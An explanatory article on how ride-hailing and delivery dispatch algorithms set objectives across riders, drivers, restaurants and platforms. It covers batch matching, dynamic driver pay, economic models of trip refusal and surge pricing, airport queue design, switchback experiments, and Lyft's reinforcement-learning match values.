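# What ride-hailing and delivery dispatch algorithms show about setting objectives for systems that serve several parties

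## How dispatch works and whose interests are at stake

Ride-hailing companies sell car trips through a phone app. A customer asks for a ride, and the company passes the request to a driver, who usually uses their own car. Meal delivery works in much the same way, with a courier bringing food from a restaurant. According to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026), the two large American ride-hailing companies, Uber and Lyft, and their Chinese counterpart, Didi, handled more than 28 billion rides and deliveries in 2024. Human dispatchers could not assign that many, so software does it. Dispatch here means the software's choice of which worker to offer which trip or delivery.

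Engineers choose a quantity for dispatch software to maximise or minimise, called its objective, and the software searches for the assignments that come closest to achieving it. The results affect several groups of people, who do not all want the same quantity optimised and who change their behaviour when the results change. Ride-hailing is a good setting for studying how to set an objective under those conditions, because the apps record every trip, price and decision, and because, as Hall notes, the companies run experiments on a scale that economists rarely get.

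### The parties

Riders want a low fare and a short wait, and will give up some of one for the other. Lyft randomly varied prices and waiting times across 14.8 million ride requests. Economists whose work Hall reviews used the results to estimate that the average rider values time at $19.38 an hour, and at one and a half times that during peak commuting times. At $19.38 an hour, cutting five minutes off a wait is worth about $1.60 to the rider.

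Drivers want high, predictable hourly earnings, and many also want to choose their hours. One estimate in Hall's review is that the median Uber driver benefits more than twice as much from flexible work as from a job with fixed hours. Hourly earnings depend on how a driver's time is spent as well as on pay per trip. Uber (2022), in slides for a 2018 meeting at MIT, divided a driver's hour into idle time, time on the way to a pickup and time with a passenger. Idle time, or standby time, is when the driver is logged in and available but has no trip. Utilisation is the share of working time that a driver spends on paid trips. Researchers disagree about whether the drive to the pickup belongs in that share, so utilisation figures are comparable only if their definitions match.

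The platform wants revenue and growth. Investors watch gross bookings, which cover what customers spend on rides and deliveries, including the part that goes to drivers and restaurants but not tips. Uber's gross bookings were $49.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 21% from a year earlier, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Misses Estimates Even as Rideshare, Delivery Trips Soar*. Delivery is now nearly half of the business. A year later, delivery bookings were within $1 billion of ride bookings, according to Szumski (2026) in *Uber Earnings*. Delivery also involves the restaurant, which wants more orders than it would get alone and a courier who arrives when the food is ready, so that the courier doesn't have to wait and the meal doesn't get cold.

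All of these parties gain when a trip happens that otherwise would not have, but they disagree over how to divide the money and who does the waiting. Riders get short waits when many drivers are idle nearby. "They have no cost, but we have cost," one driver says of Uber in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the company in Britain designed together with drivers. The audit points out that Uber pays drivers there only for time on the way to a pickup and on the trip, so it can enlarge the pool of waiting drivers at almost no cost to itself.

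This has a limit, because drivers can leave or work for a competitor. In November 2026 Szumski listed driver shortages outside the United States, caused partly by high fuel prices, as a new worry for Uber. *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機* (顏, 2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, confirmed the company would cut rider discounts and put the money into driver incentives. The platform has to serve every side well enough that they stay, but it has a good deal of discretion above that minimum.

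### One trip through the system

When a rider opens a ride-hailing app, pricing software quotes a fare, perhaps with a coupon applied, and an estimated arrival time. Other programs have already offered drivers bonuses to log in or move towards busy districts. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Lyft on its own system, puts matching at the centre of these programs. Prices and coupons affect how many people request a ride, incentives affect how many drivers are around, and the matching program has to pair the riders and drivers available.

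When a rider requests a trip, the dispatch program can assign a driver, hold the request for a few seconds in case a better match appears, or reject it. Uber's own account of its practice, *Matching riders with drivers*, describes location, meaning driving time through streets and traffic, as the most important input. It also lists vehicle type and special rules such as airport queues.

A driver then gets an offer and may refuse it, which takes about ten seconds on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. A rider with an unattractive trip can therefore wait two minutes while twelve drivers in an airport queue refuse it, and many riders cancel at that point. Uber also has a feature, Trip Radar, that shows one trip to several drivers at once and gives it to whoever accepts first.

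The rider or driver can still cancel after a match is accepted, and Lyft's program can reassign the driver to a different rider. It can also line up the driver's next rider before the current one gets out. After the drop-off, the platform charges the rider, pays the driver and keeps the difference, less taxes and fees.

### The matching problem

The obvious way to match, which computer scientists call greedy matching, is to give each rider the closest free driver as soon as the request comes in, but this can make total pickup time longer than necessary. Azagirre and colleagues show this with an example of two drivers. Rider 1 requests a trip at 6:00. Driver A is three minutes away and Driver B two, so the greedy rule sends B. At 6:01 Rider 2 requests a trip, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is taken, so A makes the ten-minute drive, and the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total.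 If the program had waited for both requests, it could have sent A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

Lyft therefore collects all open requests and available drivers every few seconds and solves the whole batch together. Let $a_{ij}$ equal 1 if the program matches rider $i$ with driver $j$, and 0 if it does not. Let $w_{ij}$ be a number, the weight, for how good that match would be. The program then solves

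$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every driver } j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every rider } i.$$

The formula selects the set of matches with the highest total weight, with at most one rider per driver and one driver per rider. Shared rides need a more complicated version. Standard methods solve this quickly, even for a large city. What counts as a good match depends entirely on the weights and on the filters that rule out some pairs beforehand, and people at the company choose both.

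If the weight falls as pickup time rises, the program minimises total pickup time, and in Lyft's example it finds the 8-minute solution. Rider 1 then waits three minutes instead of two under the greedy rule. The loss is small and most people would call the trade fair, but one person bears it for the benefit of another.

The choice gets harder when more than time is at stake. In an invented example, two drivers, Ana and Ben, are available to three riders, Kit, Lou and Max. Kit wants a 5-minute ride for $8, Lou a 20-minute ride for $20, and Max a 40-minute ride for $28 that needs a large car. Ana has a large car and is 10 minutes from Kit, 5 from Lou and 2 from Max. Ben has a small car and is 3 minutes from Kit and 4 from Lou. Drivers keep 75% of the fare, and so far today Ana has earned $50 and Ben $40. Ben's car is too small for Max, so there are four ways to give each driver one rider.

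| Match | Total pickup wait | Total driver time used | Total fares | Earnings today, Ana / Ben | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Lou, Ben–Kit | 8 min | 33 min | $28 | $65 / $46 | Most trips |
| Ana–Max, Ben–Kit | 5 min | 50 min | $36 | $71 / $46 | Shortest wait |
| Ana–Max, Ben–Lou | 6 min | 66 min | $48 | $71 / $55 | Highest revenue |
| Ana–Kit, Ben–Lou | 14 min | 39 min | $28 | $56 / $55 | Most equal earnings |

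Every match serves two riders, so the platform completes the most trips by choosing the match that uses the least driver time, which leaves the most time for later requests. Each of the four reasonable objectives leads to a different match. The choice also matters to the riders, since Kit goes without a ride only if the platform maximizes revenue, and Lou only if it minimizes waits.

Three of these objectives are easy to express as weights. For revenue, the weight is the fare, and for waits or trips, it is a constant minus the minutes used. Equality is harder because the gap between two drivers depends on what both of them get, so a weight on a single pair generally can't represent it. A designer has to approximate, for instance by adding weight to pairs whose driver has earned little that day.

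In practice, the weights also have to account for how a match affects later trips. When few drivers are free, the nearest may be far away, and long pickups take up drivers' time, leaving even fewer free. Economists call this spiral a wild goose chase. A trip also moves the driver, so a ride to an airport that is short of cars is worth more than its fare. Lyft now sets its weights with a learning algorithm that estimates a driver's future earnings from each place and time.

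Any such weight is a stand-in for what somebody wants. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. People then work to improve the measure, including in ways that do nothing for its original purpose. A matching team judged on the average wait of the riders it serves could improve its score by turning away everyone who is far from a driver.

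### From a share of the fare to a price for each trip

The weights determine who gets a trip, while the pay rule sets what the trip pays, and that rule has changed a great deal. In the early years, drivers received a fixed percentage of the passenger's fare, according to *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026). Uber's take rate in Britain, the share of the fare it kept, was 20% and later 25%. The fare depended on distance and duration, so drivers could work out their pay with simple arithmetic. Binns and colleagues observe that this arrangement also tied drivers' interests to the platform's, because drivers earned proportionally more when Uber charged customers more.

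Surge pricing raises fares, and usually pay, where requests exceed available drivers. It was originally a multiplier on the fare, so drivers' pay stayed tied to what riders paid. At 2x, a $10 fare became $20, and a driver on a 75% share got $15 instead of $7.50. The higher price discourages some riders and gives drivers a reason to head for the area.

Uber broke the link between rider fares and driver pay by changing the fares first. In 2016, it began quoting riders an exact price in advance instead of an estimate (Fortune, 2016). Drivers soon noticed that their pay still followed the old distance-based rates. By the next spring, one driver had sued in California, alleging a scheme to defraud drivers. But Fortune (2017) also noted that the new system sometimes charged riders less than the standard fare while driver pay stayed the same.

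Under the new system, Uber's cut was no longer set by a rule but was whatever the rider paid minus what the driver earned. In a later notice to Californian drivers, Uber explicitly changed its service fee from 25% to this difference. The same notice changed surge from a multiplier to a dollar amount, such as $3. Doubling the fare is worth much more on a long trip than on a short one, whereas a $3 surge is worth the same on both.

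Companies next began using algorithms to set drivers' pay. Uber started testing this on American drivers in 2021, after Instacart, DoorDash and Shipt had done it for their grocery and meal couriers. Bellon (2022) reported for Reuters that Uber's pilot covered 24 cities by February 2022. Under this system, called dynamic pay, an algorithm sets the amount for each trip, which replaces a fixed share of the fare or a fixed rate per mile and minute. On its page for drivers, Uber lists time to pickup, time to destination and demand at the destination among the factors, and says it will no longer post set time and distance rates.

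In return, drivers could now see the pay and the destination before accepting a trip, which they had long asked for and Uber had resisted for fear that they would cherry-pick trips. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) followed Sam Vance, a full-time driver in Columbus, Ohio. On one 20.9-mile trip the customer paid $30, Vance got $14, Uber got $13 and the rest was sales tax. Vance reckoned that the old rates would have paid about $21. Uber's take rate on that trip was 43% of the fare including tax, or 48% excluding it. Published take rates differ because of such choices in calculation as well as real differences in the share taken. Uber replied that Vance's trips were not necessarily representative, that long trips would pay less and short ones more, and that it had seen no effect on earnings in the cities that had used the system longest.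 A couple of screenshots cannot show whether drivers got a good bargain overall, and measuring what happened to pay in Britain and the United States took audits of far more trips.

Britain got its version in 2023, starting in London, and the rider's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. Binns and colleagues quote Khosrowshahi describing the direction to investors as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch had told The Markup that such a system could learn the lowest rate a driver will take. Toh had no evidence that Uber was doing this, but objected that secrecy made it impossible to check. Riders have a similar complaint. In June 2026, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quoted different customers very different prices for identical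 trips.

Lyft has partly restored the link between what riders pay and what drivers earn. Since February 2024, initially only in its major markets, it has guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their riders pay after external fees such as taxes, and has shown them the split on each ride. The guarantee applies to weekly totals, so a driver can still receive less than 70% on a single trip.

Without a rate card, a driver has to judge each offer individually and quickly. Vance said that Trip Radar left a second or two to tap before another driver did. In that rush, Vance once accepted what turned out to be a five-hour round trip to Cleveland for $90, a drive that used to pay at least $140.

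## Mathematical models of drivers who choose their trips

A driver who can refuse an offer has to compare it with what might come next, as Vance did with the trip to Cleveland. Pay and dispatch rules change that comparison. Economists study the effect by specifying what drivers know and want, working out what such drivers would do, and looking for rules that lead to better results. They can use such a model to prove that a rule gives drivers a reason to refuse trips, but they need data to find out how many real drivers act on that reason.

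### The wild goose chase

The simplest model leaves refusals out altogether. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain the spiral of long pickups and ever fewer free drivers by counting how many drivers are idle, on the way to a rider, or carrying one. Let $L$ be the number of working drivers, $I$ the number who are idle, and $Q$ the number of trips per minute. Each trip takes $a$ minutes to reach the rider and $t$ minutes with the rider on board. Then

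$$L = I + aQ + tQ, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{L - I}{a + t}.$$

The top of the fraction is the number of busy drivers, and the bottom is how long each trip keeps a driver busy. When fewer drivers are idle, the top rises because more are busy, but the bottom also rises because the nearest free car is further away.

A hypothetical example shows which effect is larger. A district has 100 drivers, and trips take 15 minutes once the rider is on board. Pickup takes $20/\sqrt{I}$ minutes, where $I$ is the number of idle drivers, so quadrupling the idle drivers halves the pickup time, as it would if cars drove in straight lines across open ground.

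| Idle drivers | Pickup time | Total time per trip | Trips completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 min | 19 min | 237 |
| 16 | 5 min | 20 min | 252 |
| 4 | 10 min | 25 min | 230 |
| 1 | 20 min | 35 min | 170 |

Going from 25 idle drivers to 16 is a reasonable trade, since riders wait a minute longer but the same drivers complete more trips. Below about 12 idle drivers, further reductions make riders wait longer and drivers complete fewer trips.

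Suppose the district has 16 idle drivers when a concert ends. New requests reduce that number to 4, and the platform sends each rider the nearest car immediately, although it is now ten minutes away. The drivers then complete 230 trips an hour instead of 252, while more people want to travel. Requests come in faster than drivers finish trips, so each driver who becomes free is sent across the district at once to pick up another rider. When only one driver is idle, the drivers together complete 170 trips an hour. Each completes 1.7 instead of 2.5 and earns a third less at the same fares. Some go home, which leaves fewer drivers for the same crowd.

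A higher price stops a chase because fewer riders request trips. Drivers who finish a trip then stay free long enough to get a nearby request, so pickups are shorter and the same drivers complete more trips. Raising the price during a chase therefore increases the number of trips, whereas a price rise normally reduces it. Castillo and colleagues prove that some price is always high enough to end a chase, and that raising the price during a chase benefits both drivers and the platform. Riders as a group may gain or lose, depending on how much they value the shorter wait.

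The model fits Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017 fairly well. One of its three authors worked at Uber. For a given number of drivers, completed trips fell once the expected pickup time passed about five minutes. In the model, a chase begins when the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on their way to a pickup drops below a threshold somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. The ratio was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the half-hour periods and below 0.25 in 1.4%, even though surge pricing was running throughout.

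In simulations of the model fitted to Manhattan, Castillo and colleagues found that prices 30% below the best level reduced total welfare by 41%, while prices 30% above it reduced welfare by less than 4%. A platform that had to charge the same price all week therefore did best in the simulations with a high one, at about the 92nd percentile of the prices it would charge with surge. Castillo later estimated the gain to riders from surge at 3.57% of gross revenue, a figure Hall cites.

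Platforms could also limit how far they send drivers, so that riders wait until a nearby car is free. The 2017 paper reports that product leaders at Uber would have been very reluctant to do this, because riders like to see a car coming as soon as they request one. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), concludes that some changes to matching prevent the chase, though surge pricing performs better. The danger that surge pricing guards against therefore comes partly from the platform's choice to dispatch a car immediately, however far away it is.

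### Which trips to accept

Drivers in that model decide whether to work, but once they are working they take every trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, study the decision to accept or refuse. Their trips differ only in length, and a driver chooses which lengths to accept so as to earn as much as possible per hour in the long run, waiting included. The driver's earnings rate is

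$$R = \frac{W}{T},$$

where $W$ is the average pay for an accepted trip and $T$ is the average time from the end of one trip to the end of the next. Refusing poorly paid trips raises $W$, but it also raises $T$, because the driver waits longer for a trip worth accepting.

When conditions never change, a driver's best strategy is to accept any trip that pays at least a threshold amount per minute and refuse the rest, whatever their length. If pay is proportional to length, all trips pay the same per minute, so the best strategy is to accept them all. Economists call a pay rule incentive compatible when accepting every trip is the driver's best strategy.

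In a simple example, half of the trips requested last 10 minutes and pay $5, and the other half last 40 minutes and pay $20. A request arrives every five minutes on average. A driver who accepts everything earns an average of $12.50 every 30 minutes, or $25 an hour. A driver who accepts only long trips waits an average of ten minutes for each one and earns $20 every 50 minutes, or $24 an hour. A driver who accepts only short trips earns $15 an hour.

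### Multiplying pay or adding to it

Real conditions change, so in Garg and Nazerzadeh's second model the market switches at random between ordinary times and surges. A trip's pay depends on conditions when it starts. A driver who begins a long trip just before a surge ends therefore earns the surge rate all the way to the destination.

If surge pricing multiplies a trip's pay, drivers have a reason to refuse some trips. During a surge, they gain by refusing short trips, because a short trip may use up their only chance of a long one at the higher rate. Outside a surge, they gain by refusing long trips, which could keep them busy at the ordinary rate through the next surge.

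The form of surge changes how the platform divides $50 between the same two trips. Doubling pay gives $10 for the short trip and $40 for the long one, while adding $12.50 to each gives $17.50 and $32.50.

Now suppose a surge has ten minutes left and a driver is offered the short trip, which would take exactly that long. Refusing it gives the driver a three-in-four chance of a long trip that starts six minutes from now and ends at minute 46. A fair comparison includes everything the driver earns up to minute 46. Ordinary work after the surge pays $25 an hour, so a driver who is free at minute 10 makes $15 in the remaining 36 minutes.

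| Surge rule | Accept the short trip | Refuse and hope for a long one |
|---|---|---|
| Pay doubles | $10 + $15 = $25.00 | ¾ × $40 + ¼ × $15 = $33.75 |
| Pay rises by $12.50 | $17.50 + $15 = $32.50 | ¾ × $32.50 + ¼ × $15 = $28.13 |

A driver does better to refuse the short trip when pay is doubled, but to accept it when a flat sum is added. The long trip is also worth taking with the flat sum. A driver offered it first earns $32.50 in 40 minutes by accepting, but can expect about $24 by refusing and hoping for a short trip at the same odds.

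The flat sum approximates a more complicated rule. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that, during a surge, the following formula can make accepting every trip the best choice:

$$w(\tau) = m\tau + z\,q(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the trip, $m$ is a rate per minute, $z$ is a dollar amount, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the market is back to normal when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the normal periods between them average an hour, that probability is 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute one. The second term is then 1.7 times as large for the long trip. With a multiplier, the extra pay would be four times as large, and with a flat sum it would be the same for both trips, so the second term is much closer to a flat sum. A flat sum is also easy to show on a map in the driver's app.

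It does worse than a multiplier when a surge lasts most of the day, because conditions are then nearly constant. If surges are lucrative enough, no pay rule for ordinary times can make every long trip worth accepting, because drivers earn more by waiting for the surge.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Garg and Nazerzadeh used public data from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that used a multiplier. They analysed 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers from February to April 2017. For each trip, they looked for a second driver who had just dropped off a rider nearby and was still free, and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. The difference estimates what the trip was worth to the driver who took it.

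Under the multiplier, only trips longer than the median became more valuable as surge rose. Even at high surge levels, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. When pay was recalculated with a flat sum, keeping total spending at each surge level the same, trips of all lengths became more valuable as surge rose, and short trips at high surge gained about $15 an hour. RideAustin never tried the flat sum, so the recalculation assumes that drivers would have behaved as they did under the multiplier.

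Uber did adopt it. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and according to the paper, its theory informed the design of Uber's additive surge. Additive surge replaced the multiplier with a dollar amount, the change described in the notice to Californian drivers.

Incentive compatibility depends only on how trips pay relative to one another. If the platform halved every payment in the example, including the ordinary ones, the driver's best choices would stay the same. Garg and Nazerzadeh use this property in an appendix on a profit-maximising platform. The platform scales pay down until drivers earn only what they could get elsewhere, and they still accept every trip. Drivers may therefore accept every offer because pay is well balanced across trips, even if it is low.

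### Prices across a city and an evening

A trip also changes the driver's location, which Garg and Nazerzadeh leave out of their model but Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) include in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*. They point out that when prices are much higher in one district than in the next, drivers just outside the expensive district turn off the app and drive in, and that drivers who expect prices to jump at a certain time refuse trips and wait.

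The main example is set at 9:50 on Super Bowl night, ten minutes before the game ends. Two drivers are at the stadium and a third is nearby. Software that considers only current requests sends all three on cheap trips. At 10:00, four riders at the stadium are willing to pay far more, but no driver is there to take them. A driver who obeys the software gains at most 5 after costs, in the example's units, while one who refuses the cheap trip and waits gains 25. Total welfare also rises, so the refusal partly corrects a bad dispatch decision, and a platform that simply punished refusals would lose that correction.

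The proposed software plans every driver's movements over a short period, such as half an hour, and sets a separate price for each combination of origin, destination and starting time. At these prices, no driver could gain by taking a different route. In the Super Bowl example, the best plan has all three drivers at the stadium at 10:00 and raises total welfare from at most 25 to 205. If a driver ignores the plan, the software recalculates the plan and prices from the drivers' current locations.

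Several sets of prices would usually support the best plan, and Ma and colleagues use the set that gives drivers the least. Each driver then gains exactly what one more driver in the same position would add to total welfare. The proof that drivers will follow the plan, even after someone has departed from it, depends on giving drivers only this minimum. It also requires each driver to expect the others to follow the plan, and Ma and colleagues prove that any mechanism with the same economic properties must require this too.

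### Airport queues

Sometimes a platform can't adjust prices enough to make all trips equally attractive. *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Chicago's O'Hare airport, where a short trip pays $10 to $20 and a long one about $60. Tripling short fares would drive riders away, and minimum rates per mile and minute prevent the platform from cutting pay for long trips. Drivers wait in a virtual queue, and each request goes to the driver at the front, then down the line until someone accepts.

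In a worked example of an airport queue, each minute brings one request worth $75 to a driver, six worth $25 and three worth $15. Five drivers arrive per minute, and each could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. A driver will wait up to 150 minutes for a $75 trip rather than take a $25 one, because the extra $50 is what the driver could earn elsewhere in that time. The first 150 drivers in the queue therefore all refuse $25 trips, and riders give up after 12 refusals. As a result, the airport completes one trip a minute when it could complete five. Drivers keep joining until the queue is 225 long, when the earnings they forgo by waiting equal the $75 the trip pays and they gain nothing by joining.

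The platform could offer the $25 trips directly to the 150th driver, who would accept in order to skip the rest of the queue. This brings the airport back to five trips a minute and leaves every driver $25 better off after waiting costs. But the drivers at the front, who have waited longest, would no longer get offers of medium-priced trips, and the paper predicts that drivers would find this unfair.

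The preferred design divides the queue into groups. Each request goes first to a random driver in the front group and, if that driver refuses, to a random driver in the next group back. Drivers near the front still get the first chance at every trip, but they have more to lose by refusing than in an ordinary queue, because the next offer may well go to someone else in their group. In an example with eight drivers arriving per minute, this design completes as many trips as picking drivers at random from the whole queue, and drivers gain $15 on average under both. The standard deviation of their gains falls from about $22 with random picking to $9 with groups. In simulations with Chicago trip data, the grouped queue also produced more revenue, more completed trips and higher driver earnings than the ordinary queue.

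### Hiding the destination

A cruder way to stop drivers from refusing trips is to hide the information they would use to decide, as Uber did for years by not showing the destination until pickup. Romanyuk and Smolin (2018) argue in *Cream Skimming and Information Design in Matching Markets* that withholding such information can benefit drivers as well as riders.

In a simple example, 100 identical drivers together get 80 requests every 20 minutes. Each trip takes 20 minutes. Half of the trips pay the driver $20 and half pay $4, and riders give up if their driver refuses. If drivers can see what a trip pays, they take only the $20 trips, because 20 minutes of their time is worth more than $4. They complete 40 trips for $800 every 20 minutes, or $24 an hour each. If they can't tell the trips apart, they accept all of them, since the average trip pays $12. They then complete 80 trips for $960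 every 20 minutes, or $28.80 an hour each, and every rider gets a ride.

Drivers who can see the pay won't reach this result by themselves. If everybody else accepted every trip, one driver who refused the $4 trips could make about $40 an hour. Each refusal also keeps a driver in the pool, competing with other drivers for the next good request. Romanyuk and Smolin prove that full information always causes this problem in their model, and that when drivers are all alike, the platform can remove it by sending only a recommendation to accept or refuse. All recommended trips then look the same to drivers, so they have no reason to refuse one and wait for a better one.

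The case for hiding trip details is weaker when drivers differ. If many of them would lose money on the worst trips, a blind offer may lead them to refuse even good ones, and full disclosure can then be the best policy. For intermediate cases, a suggested policy is to show drivers the exact details of unattractive trips, such as rides to remote places, but not enough about the others to tell good trips from middling ones.

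The main objection is that hiding information shifts risk to drivers. In Romanyuk and Smolin's model, drivers care only about their average earnings, so a bad day doesn't matter to them if a good one makes up for it. Castro and colleagues point out that if drivers at an airport had to accept whatever trip they were offered, a driver might wait two hours in line and then get one paying anything from $9 to over $60. They expect such unpredictable pay to make drivers leave the platform.

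How much the lottery hurts drivers depends on how many of them there are. In the airport example with five arriving drivers a minute, compulsory acceptance looks good. Nobody waits, one driver in five gets $75, and the rest get the same $25 they would net under direct offers. If drivers outnumber requests, however, they will queue for 81 minutes, the time it would take to earn the average trip's $27 elsewhere at $20 an hour. The three in ten who then draw a $15 trip end up $12 worse off than if they had worked elsewhere, whereas under direct offers all drivers would break even. This variation matters much more to a driver who completes a few trips a day than to a platform that completes thousands.

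Hiding the destination also doesn't always work, because experienced drivers phone the rider to ask where they're going and cancel if they don't like the answer. That is worse for the rider than a quick refusal. Some places also legally limit a platform's power to make drivers accept trips. California's Proposition 22, under which app drivers can count as independent contractors, prohibits the company from requiring them to accept any specific request. Once drivers can see a trip and are free to refuse it, the platform has to rely on pay or the design of the queue to get them to accept.

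### What the models assume

All of these models of refusal assume that drivers know a great deal. Garg and Nazerzadeh's driver knows how often requests arrive and how often surges begin and end. Castro and colleagues' drivers know their place in the queue and the demand for every destination, and Ma and colleagues assume that everyone knows all supply and demand for the whole planning period. Real drivers had 15 seconds to answer an offer on Uber or Lyft when Castro and colleagues wrote. Incentive-compatible pay makes lacking this information less of a problem for drivers, because a beginner who accepts everything does as well as an expert. The platform still has to estimate the same quantities to set the pay, and will get some of them wrong.

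The models also include only one platform, and Ma and colleagues say that they ignore competition. A driver with both Uber and Lyft open loses less by refusing a trip, because the other app may offer one during the wait. Pay that is just enough to secure acceptance in the model could therefore be too little in a city with two apps. Competition also changes the wild goose chase, because riders put off by a surge on one app can switch to the other and overload it.

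Finally, the models assume that drivers act alone. The proofs show that no single driver can gain by behaving differently, and in Garg and Nazerzadeh's model a driver cannot influence when surges happen. But drivers who log off together can cause a surge, and *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) treats repeated, short-lived price peaks as a sign of such artificial shortages.

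## Experiments run by the platforms

Ride-hailing companies can test a dispatch rule on real drivers, who know less than the drivers in the models and may respond differently. Online companies usually run an A/B test, in which they randomly split users into two groups, give one group the new version and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if the version one group gets doesn't affect the other group. With riders in the same city, it does, because they share drivers.

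### When both groups share the drivers

In an invented example, 100 people request a ride in a busy hour, and 60 drivers can each take one rider. The company tests a program that assigns drivers a little faster, but uses it for only half of the riders. Those 50 riders get 40 of the drivers, and the other 50 get 20. In the test, the new program appears to double the number of rides. When the company extends it to everybody, 60 people get a ride, as before.

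An A/B test can also hide a real improvement. Azagirre and colleagues consider what would happen if Lyft used its new matching algorithm for half its users. The algorithm would spread drivers better across the city. Riders in both groups would benefit, so comparing the groups would miss much of the gain. Both errors come from interference, where one group's treatment affects the other group's results.

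A switchback experiment gets around this by turning the new algorithm on and off for a whole market in alternating blocks of time. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies of dairy cows around 1940, where researchers alternated each cow's diet because some cows give much more milk than others. In ride-hailing, its main advantage is that everyone in the market is under the same algorithm at any given moment.

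The difficulty is that one block affects the next. Hu and Wager give the example of comparing a careful matching program, which keeps drivers free where they will soon be needed, with a greedy one that always sends the nearest driver. When the greedy program takes over, it starts with well-placed drivers and does unusually well. When the careful program returns, it starts with drivers the greedy one has left poorly placed. The test therefore understates the benefit of careful matching.

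Suppose careful matching produces 110 trips an hour and greedy matching 100, but for an hour after each switch the market still performs as it did under the other program. With two-hour blocks, both programs average 105 trips an hour, so careful matching appears to add nothing. With four-hour blocks, the averages are 107.5 and 102.5, a difference of 5, which is half the true one. If analysts discard the first hour of every block, they get the full difference of 10.

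Discarding data in this way also makes long experiments more worthwhile. Hu and Wager prove that in their model, without discarding, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. With a well-chosen discard period, the experiment needs to be a little more than four times as long.

Lyft discards data from just before and just after each switch, since a request made at the end of one block may still be open when the next begins. The company also pairs its blocks. In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, Lyft randomly chooses whether to run the new algorithm in a region from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday. The next hour uses the other algorithm, and a week later Lyft reverses both. Each algorithm therefore runs once in every hour of the week, which matters because demand on a Monday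 night is very different from demand on a Saturday night.

One-hour blocks were too short to test Lyft's new algorithm. The algorithm can move drivers only by giving them trips that end in the right places, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched it on. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, which is unusually long for the company. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains that the precision of a switchback depends on the number of blocks. A week has 168 one-hour blocks but only 42 four-hour ones, so each version of the algorithm took much longer to test.

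### How Lyft puts a value on a match

Lyft's algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly acts, observes a reward and adjusts its later choices to increase that reward. Lyft's engineers model a single driver and apply the same model to all drivers, because treating the entire dispatch system as one decision-maker would involve an unmanageable number of ways to assign thousands of riders.

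The driver's state, $s$, consists of location, time, and nearby supply and demand. In each state, the driver either serves a request or waits. The reward, $r$, is what the driver earns from the trip, or zero for waiting. The value function, $V(s)$, is what an available driver in that state can expect to earn over the following hours, with later earnings counting slightly less.

Azagirre and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One takes a $45 trip to San Francisco, then other rides, and earns $300 in total. The other takes fewer trips or stops early, and earns $150. If these two are typical, the value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is the average of their earnings, $225.

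The program updates its estimates after every match:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right).$$

Here $s'$ is the driver's state at the destination, $d$ is the length of the trip, $\gamma$ is the discount on later earnings, and $\alpha$ controls how far one trip can move the estimate. Suppose a driver takes the $45 trip from Oakland and arrives where the value is $200. Ignoring the discount, the total is $245, which is $20 more than the estimate of $225. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the program raises the Oakland value by $2. The program treats waiting as a four-second trip that pays nothing, so values fall in places where drivers sit idle.

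Few trips start in the same place at the same minute, so the program builds each value from shared components for districts, times of day and vehicle types. Lyft preferred this method to a neural network because its engineers could understand it better. The algorithm updated its values constantly, which let it adapt to unusual days. In Miami, estimated values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when there were many riders and few drivers, and fell again a few days later.

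To choose between matches, the program calculates what each one adds to a driver's prospects. This quantity is the advantage:

$$\Delta(s,a) = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right).$$

The action $a$ is the match, $r$ is now the expected reward from it, and $p$ is the probability that someone cancels. A cancellation leaves the driver in place, so the driver's location changes only with probability $1-p$. Lyft's matching problem uses the advantage as the weight $w_{ij}$.

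In an invented example without discounts or cancellations, a rider wants a $20 trip to a district where the value on arrival is $210. One nearby driver is downtown, where the value is $225, and another is in a quiet suburb, where it is $190. The advantage is 20 + 210 − 225 = $5 for the downtown driver and 20 + 210 − 190 = $40 for the suburban driver. The program sends the suburban driver, which leaves the downtown driver free for the next request there.

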